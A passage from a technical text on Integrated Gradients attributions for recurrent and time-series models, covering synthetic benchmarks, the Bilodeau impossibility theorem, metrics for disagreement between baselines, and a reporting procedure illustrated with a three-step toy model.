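Researchers often generate synthetic series so that they know which entries determine the label. Jang and colleagues point out that a trained model might not use those entries. Switch-Feature, one of their own datasets, shows how much the entries a model uses can differ from the ones that determine the label.

Each series has 100 steps and three features, and it switches at random between three regimes. The regime determines which feature the label depends on at each step, and the test counts that feature as the correct answer. But the model is not given the regime and has to infer it from the feature values, whose averages differ between regimes. A model that predicts well should therefore also rely on values that the test counts as irrelevant.

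The two kinds of test gave conflicting rankings on this dataset. ContraLSP, a mask-based comparison method, found the designated entries with a precision of 0.970 and a recall of 0.851, while IG reached 0.918 and 0.433. On CPD, IG scored higher, with 0.196 against 0.158 for ContraLSP. The GRU may have relied on other entries, as the design suggests it should, or the deletion test may have favoured IG. Knowing how the data were generated is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

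### LSTMs with hand-set weights

Hao (2020) set the networks' weights by hand, which removes doubt about what the models use. The simplest network decides whether a string has more a's than b's by adding a fixed amount to its memory cell for every "a" and subtracting the same amount for every "b". Attributions should therefore be about the same size for every letter, with opposite signs for "a" and "b". IG with a zero baseline produced this pattern. A vector of zeros adds nothing to the cell, so zero is an empty input for this network.

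Hao's deletion test on the two ordered-pair networks needed no replacement values, because it removed letters and recomputed the attributions after each removal. The shorter string is always a valid input for that task, but sensor data can rarely be shortened this way. Removing a day from a river record, for example, moves all the earlier days closer to the forecast.

Occlusion sets one letter at a time to zeros and measures the change in output. The results for both IG and occlusion depend heavily on the network. The figures are the average share of the string that Hao had to delete, over 100 strings (lower is better).

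| Method | Counting network | Network that resets |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion with zeros | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Random deletion | 96.1% | 96.1% |

IG was better on one network and occlusion was better on the other, although both methods use zeros. So even which method is better can differ between recurrent models that make the same predictions.

IG with a zero baseline did poorly on the network that resets, but Hao did not try other baselines, so it is unknown whether another would have worked better. These networks are also far simpler than trained ones, and Hao notes that in practice nobody knows which kind of computation a trained network performs.

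### A system with known equations

The Lorenz-63 study uses a different kind of known answer, reference explanations that Higgs and colleagues calculated from the system's governing equations alone. They also trained a feedforward network with three hidden layers to forecast the system's three variables 0.25 time units ahead, with a test error of 0.67% on a normalised scale.

They built separate references for plain gradients, for methods with a hidden baseline, and for methods such as IG, where the analyst supplies the baseline (here, the system's mean state). They could therefore compare gradients with physical gradients, and attributions with physical attributions of the same kind. They conclude that the families of methods measure different things and do not approximate a single true explanation.

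The network's explanations could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best. This is possible because accuracy depends on the outputs at states the system visits, while attributions also depend on slopes. Two functions can agree at every visited state and still have different slopes in directions the system never takes. An IG path towards the mean state may run in such directions.

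A mismatch with the physics is thus evidence about the network, because a correct attribution method should reproduce the network's errors. It is not evidence about the baseline, because the analyst would calculate a different physical reference for each baseline, and each would be correct for its own comparison. The method also needs known equations, which are not available for rivers or patients, and this experiment did not include a recurrent model.

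### What a test can rule out

Tests can still detect some faults. The completeness check detects numerical error. To detect off-distribution inputs, an analyst can extend the earlier check of the baseline's hidden states to the deletion test, comparing the LSTM's last hidden and cell states after each deletion with their range on the training windows. If the states leave that range after 50 deletions, for example, the rest of the curve mostly measures how the model reacts to unfamiliar input.

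A test can also show that a method fails at a task the analyst stated beforehand. Suppose a flood manager asks which readings would have lowered the forecast most if they had been normal for the season. The right test is then a deletion test that replaces readings with their seasonal normals. IG with a seasonal baseline should do well in it. If another method with the same baseline does much better, the problem is IG's straight path or the number of steps.

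The same test would be biased against IG with a baseline of zero rain, which compares storms with dry days. Averaging the test over many replacement values would not make it neutral, because the analyst would still have to choose the values and their weights, just as with a reference distribution. If the manager wants to know which storms filled the river, the replacement value should be a dry day, and the seasonal baseline may well score worse than the zero-rain baseline.

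## What can be claimed and how to report it

Deletion tests can reveal faults in a set of attributions, but they cannot identify a baseline that suits every question. An analyst can still limit each claim to what the evidence supports. The table orders four kinds of claim by how much evidence each needs, with examples from the three-step model and the river model.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
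|---|---|---|
| Relative to one baseline | Compared with an all-zero window, step 3 contributed 66 of the 121 units | IG with that baseline and a small completeness gap |
| Baseline-robust | Step 2 has a positive attribution with every declared baseline | IG with each baseline in the set |
| Response of the model | A slightly higher value at step 3 would raise the output | The gradient, or further runs of the model |
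| Cause in the world | More rain on 3 May would have raised the river | An experiment, or a causal argument that draws on evidence from outside the model |

### Claims from one baseline and from several

For the window (4, 8, 6), the three-step model's attributions differed between the zero baseline, the window mean and the trailing average. Each set is correct as long as the sentence reporting it states the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues make the baseline hard to leave out by asking which features made the network predict one value "as opposed to" another.

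A baseline-robust claim holds for every baseline in a set declared beforehand. In the example, step 2 is the only step with a positive attribution in all three cases, and its attribution ranges from 21.5 to 44. The claim may not hold for baselines outside the set. With a baseline of 10 at every step, step 2 would get −28.5 because its value of 8 would be below the baseline.

The strength of such a claim depends on how different the baselines are. Two training means from overlapping periods will nearly always agree, so adding the second makes a claim look more robust than it is. An absurd baseline, such as a year at −80 °C, can make a claim fail even though it holds for every useful comparison. Each baseline in the set should therefore correspond to a question that someone might ask.

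### Why an attribution does not show how the model responds

With the trailing average as the baseline, step 3 gets an attribution of −22. This is negative because the reading, 6, is below its baseline value, 7, while the slope is positive. Raising $x_3$ from 6 to 6.1 raises the output from 121 to 123.21, though a reader could easily conclude from the negative attribution that a higher value would lower it.

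Dividing an attribution by the difference between the input and the baseline gives the average slope along the path. For the trailing-average baseline this is −22/−1 = 22, which happens to equal the slope at the input. For the zero baseline it is 66/6 = 11, half the slope at the input, because the model is less steep near zero. So this correction does not reliably recover the model's response.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. They consider a user who knows only a feature's attribution and wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output changes when that feature varies within a distance δ of its actual value. The descriptions could be "the output rises" and "the output falls". The user's decision rule has a specificity, which is the lowest probability of accepting the first description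 among all models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second description. Their main theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss gives one half for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness.
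- The method is linear in a particular sense: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own reference values.
- The baseline, or some of the reference distribution, lies more than δ away from the feature's actual value.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with a function made of two linear pieces elsewhere.

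IG meets the two conditions on the method. Two one-variable functions illustrate the proof. Let the input be 6, the baseline 7 and δ 0.5. Function A rises in a straight line from 10 at the input to 11 at the baseline. Function B has a slope of −1 between 5.5 and 6.5, so it falls from 10 at the input to 9.5 at 6.5, then climbs steeply to 11 at the baseline. IG gives the input an attribution of 10 − 11 = −1 for both functions, but a small increase in the input raises A and lowers B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a suitable model exists for every combination of attribution and local behaviour.

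Using several baselines does not solve this. In the one-variable case, each additional baseline gives the function's value at one more point, but the function can still have any slope at the input. An attribution that holds across baselines therefore doesn't establish how the model responds to changes near the input. Summing attributions over several days doesn't help either, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features.

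*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) starts from different assumptions and reaches a more pessimistic result. It argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and proposes attributing to groups instead. Neighbouring days in a weather record are strongly correlated, so grouping them may well give a better summary, but a group's summed attribution still depends on the baseline.

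### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not strictly cover LSTMs and GRUs, because standard recurrent models are smooth and can only approximate functions with sharp corners. Networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, can represent such functions exactly. The corners are probably not essential, because rounding them off changes little, and Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the effect with smooth curves.

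The theorem's condition on the baseline excludes some cases. With the trailing average, step 1 equals its reference value, so the theorem does not apply to that step, but IG gives it zero for every model, which is just as uninformative. Realistic reference inputs close to the actual input are a more useful exception. When Higgs and colleagues computed Shapley values on the Lorenz system with nearby real states as references, the resulting map resembled the plain gradient map.

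The theorem also concerns the worst case among all models in a class. Training might rule out the models that produce it, so Bilodeau and colleagues studied the average case too. They took the functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$, drew $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. They report that the signs differ for 25% to 50% of the functions if the average of $X^n$ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1.

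That condition seems incomplete. For n = 2, a reference distribution with equal weight on −0.8 and 0.8 meets it, and the signs differ for 31% of the functions. A single baseline of 0.8 also meets it, but the signs differ for only 2%. The baseline therefore strongly affects how often an attribution's sign is misleading, and the error can be rare when the baseline is close to the input.

Their experiments used small feedforward networks on five tabular datasets and convolutional networks on three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each dataset. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They then tested whether the feature's attribution could be used to infer which way the output changed, or whether the output changed substantially at all. In almost every experiment, IG and Shapley values performed close to random guessing.

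IG generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum. A possible reason is that attributions relative to a minimum always have the same sign as the average slope, as in the finance comparison. Plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did so on the images. None of the networks was recurrent, so we still have no measurement of how often IG misleads about a trained LSTM's response.

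### Evidence about the response and about causes

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient at the input is reliable for a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly. Testing every possible combination of changes can take a lot of computation. In their example with ten features, detecting over 90% of the models that respond takes about 20,000 runs. Testing one specified change takes only one extra run. In the three-step model, for example, raising $x_3$ from 6 to 7 raises the output from 121 to 144.

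Rerunning a river model with 20 mm of rain on a day that had 10 mm shows how the model responds to that edited record. A real storm would also have changed that day's solar radiation, temperature and vapour pressure. If the edited record leaves these unchanged, it may also be unlike the data the model was trained on.

An accurate explanation of a model can still be wrong about the system the model predicts. Higgs and colleagues describe a comparison by Tian and colleagues (2026) between a graph neural network for weather forecasting and a conventional physical model. The network's gradients were numerically exact but overestimated the physical sensitivity to moisture about tenfold.

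Predictive success does not establish a cause either. Higgs and colleagues also describe a recurrent network by Kim, Ho and colleagues (2022) that forecasts fine-particle pollution. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigned about 80% of the total relevance to a small subset of the inputs, and a network retrained on that subset performed about as well, so the subset is enough for forecasting. But an input in it might still be a proxy for an unmeasured cause. A causal claim would need an experiment, a trusted physical model or explicit assumptions about which variables influence which.

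### A reporting procedure

The following procedure is intended for IG on recurrent models.

1. State the question and the output. "Why is the forecast for 15 May higher than in a normal May?" determines both F and the main comparison.
2. Declare the baselines before looking at any attribution map. Give a reason for each one, and say which of them leads.
3. Record the preprocessing, the padding, the initial hidden state, F(x), each F(x′), the number of integration steps and the completeness gap.
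4. Check whether the inputs along each path are off-distribution.
5. Show the signed attributions for every declared baseline, including those that disagree with the lead.
6. Report the rank correlation, sign agreement and top-k overlap for each pair of baselines.
7. Match the wording of each claim to its evidence.

To check the path, the analyst can repeat the earlier comparison of hidden and cell states at several points between the baseline and the input, and compare the interpolated windows with training windows. Higgs and colleagues warn that a straight path can pass through physically meaningless states even when both ends are realistic. They add that nobody has yet quantified how much this distorts attributions in realistic models of the Earth system.

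If part of a path looks off-distribution, the change in output along that part is the amount it contributes to the total attribution. In the three-step model, the output halfway along the path from zero is 30.25, so the first half contributes a quarter of the total of 121. The net change can be small because large contributions cancel, so the analyst should also compute the individual attributions for that part.

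The maps need comparable scales. Mamalakis and colleagues used a colour scale five times as wide for their zero baseline as for the other three. This is reasonable when the totals differ so much, but the same colour can then represent very different amounts of attribution on two maps.

Published advice already covers much of this procedure. Mamalakis and colleagues ask researchers to choose the baseline carefully and state it explicitly. Higgs and colleagues recommend starting from the user's question, justifying the baseline, preferring inputs like those the model was trained on, and justifying any averaging or removal of signs. For comparisons with physical references, they also recommend using several agreement measures instead of one.

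The recommendations to declare baselines in advance, record the initial state, check hidden states along the path and present claims in a set order are a synthesis of the evidence on recurrent models. They are not an established standard, and nobody appears to have tested whether they lead readers to better conclusions.

### The procedure applied to the three-step model

The question is which time steps account for the output of 121, compared with an empty window. The output is the unitless value $F = h_3^2$. The inputs are not preprocessed or padded, and $h_0 = 0$ for the input and all baselines. The zero baseline is the main one because a zero adds nothing to this model's state, so it represents an empty window. The other two baselines show how much the attributions depend on that choice.

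| | Zero (lead) | Window mean | Trailing average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline x′ | (0, 0, 0) | (6, 6, 6) | (4, 6, 7) |
| Compared with | an empty window | a steady series with the same mean | the recent level at each step |
| F(x′) | 0 | 110.25 | 121 |
| F(x) − F(x′) | 121 | 10.75 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 11 | −10.75 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 44 | 21.5 | 22 |
| Step 3 | 66 | 0 | −22 |
| Completeness gap with 100 steps | 1.21 | 0.0025 | 0 |

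The attributions in the table are exact. A finite sum with m steps would leave a gap of $(s - s')^2/m$, where s and s′ are the last states for the input and the baseline. The gap of 1.21 is 1% of the output difference for the zero baseline. For the trailing average, the output difference is zero, so a percentage would be undefined and the analyst should compare the gap with the sum of the absolute attributions, which is 44. The off-distribution check is impossible here because the constructed model has no training data. A report on a trained model should include the result of that check or state that the analyst did not do it.

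### Measuring agreement between baselines

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations disagree. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 different signs, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features of interest. The researchers turned these answers into measures for comparing attribution methods, and the same measures work for comparing baselines.

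Of the 25 data scientists, 24 thought that the sizes of scores from different methods are not comparable. With IG, however, the scores for two baselines share a unit if F is the same, so an analyst can also report that step 3 moves from 66 to −22, which no rank-based measure would show.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete orders. If no values are tied,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

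where n is the number of entries and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of entry i. From highest to lowest signed attribution, steps 1, 2 and 3 have ranks 3, 2 and 1 with the zero baseline and ranks 2, 1 and 3 with the trailing average. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

Sign agreement is the share of entries whose attributions have the same sign under two baselines. Top-k overlap is the share of the k largest attributions, by absolute value, that the two baselines have in common. Krishna and colleagues call top-k overlap "feature agreement", and they calculate sign agreement only among the top features. The table uses all three steps for sign agreement and k = 2 for the overlap.

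| Pair of baselines | ρ, signed | ρ, absolute values | Sign agreement | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and window mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Zero and trailing average | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Window mean and trailing average | 0.5 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

The zero baseline and the trailing average give the same two steps the largest contributions and put the absolute values in almost the same order, but they give step 3 opposite signs. Of the pairs compared, this one would appear to agree most in a paper that reported only the top-2 overlap and least in one that reported only the signed correlation.

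The analyst must also decide how to treat zeros. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats zero as a third sign alongside positive and negative, and so does the table. If the analyst left out every step with a zero under either baseline, sign agreement would be one half for both pairs that include the zero baseline. It would be perfect for the window mean and the trailing average, but only step 2 would remain in that comparison. Higgs and colleagues leave out exact zeros and the smallest quarter of the remaining reference values, because numerical noise could determine the signs of such small numbers.

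In the Lorenz tests, when methods were compared with a physical reference of the wrong type, the signs still agreed in 65% to 76% of cases, but the correlation of the magnitudes was only 0.19 to 0.33.

The measures also depend on the size of the window. In a window with three steps, any two top-2 lists share at least one step, so the overlap is at least one half. In a river window with 1,825 inputs, two random top-10 lists would share about 0.5% of their entries on average. In long windows, the order of hundreds of negligible inputs can dominate the rank correlation. It is therefore sensible to report the top-k overlap for several values of k, such as 10, 50 and 100, chosen before looking at the results.

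### Supported and unsupported sentences

| Supported | Unsupported | Why the second sentence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with an all-zero window, step 3 made the largest contribution, 66 of 121. | Step 3 is the most important input. | Step 2 has the largest attribution with the window mean. |
| Step 2 has a positive attribution with all three declared baselines. | Step 2 has a positive attribution whatever the baseline. | With 10 at every step, it gets −28.5. |
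| Step 3 gets −22 relative to the trailing average because its value is 1 below the reference. | A higher value at step 3 would lower the output. | Raising it from 6 to 6.1 raises the output to 123.21. |
| Step 1 gets zero relative to the trailing average because it equals its reference value. | The model ignores step 1. | Raising it from 4 to 5 raises the output to 126.56. |
| Compared with a year of average weather, January's precipitation has a positive attribution for the May forecast. | January's snow caused the May flood. | The attribution describes the model and does not rule out other causes of the flood. |

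The supported sentences are longer, mainly because they include the comparison with the baseline. An analyst can shorten them by stating the baseline once at the start of a paragraph or in a figure's caption, but the baseline should appear wherever a reader might see the attribution map on its own.

### Whether several baselines confuse more than they help

Readers may not know what to do with three conflicting maps. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. These explanations came from different methods rather than different baselines, but choosing between baselines is likely to be similarly difficult.

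Using several baselines also gives the analyst more results to choose from. If an attribution's sign were random and independent for each of five baselines, the chance that at least one gave the desired sign would be 97%. Real baselines are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but an analyst who tries many baselines and publishes only one can support almost any interpretation.

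Hentschel argues that letting the question determine the baseline removes much of this discretion, and Morasso and colleagues want one optimal baseline for each input. A single justified baseline makes a report easier to read, but the same question can still allow more than one. For audits and regulatory records, Hentschel suggests a single baseline that people can inspect, namely the input closest to the average input among those with a neutral prediction.

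In his example with $F = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, that point is about (−0.37, 0.13). For the input (3, 0.2), using it as the reference gives $x_2$ an attribution of +0.07, while using his full distribution of neutral inputs gives −0.24. Both references fit the neutral question and both sets of attributions sum to 2.2, but an auditor who saw only one set would not know that the sign of $x_2$'s attribution differs between them.

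A reasonable compromise is to use one justified baseline for the main result and the others as a sensitivity check. The main text can show the attribution map for the main baseline and include a sentence on how the attributions change with the others, and an appendix can show the other maps. For the three-step model, that sentence could be: "Step 2 stayed positive with both alternative baselines, but step 3 fell from the largest contribution to zero with one and became negative with the other."

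Declaring the baselines in advance limits selective reporting only if the analyst cannot predict the results. With IG, the results are sometimes easy to predict. An analyst who knows that more rain raises the forecast can tell that a baseline above the day's rainfall will probably make that day's attribution negative. A rule that covers every window, such as "the training mean for the calendar date", is harder to choose for its expected results than a baseline picked for one forecast.
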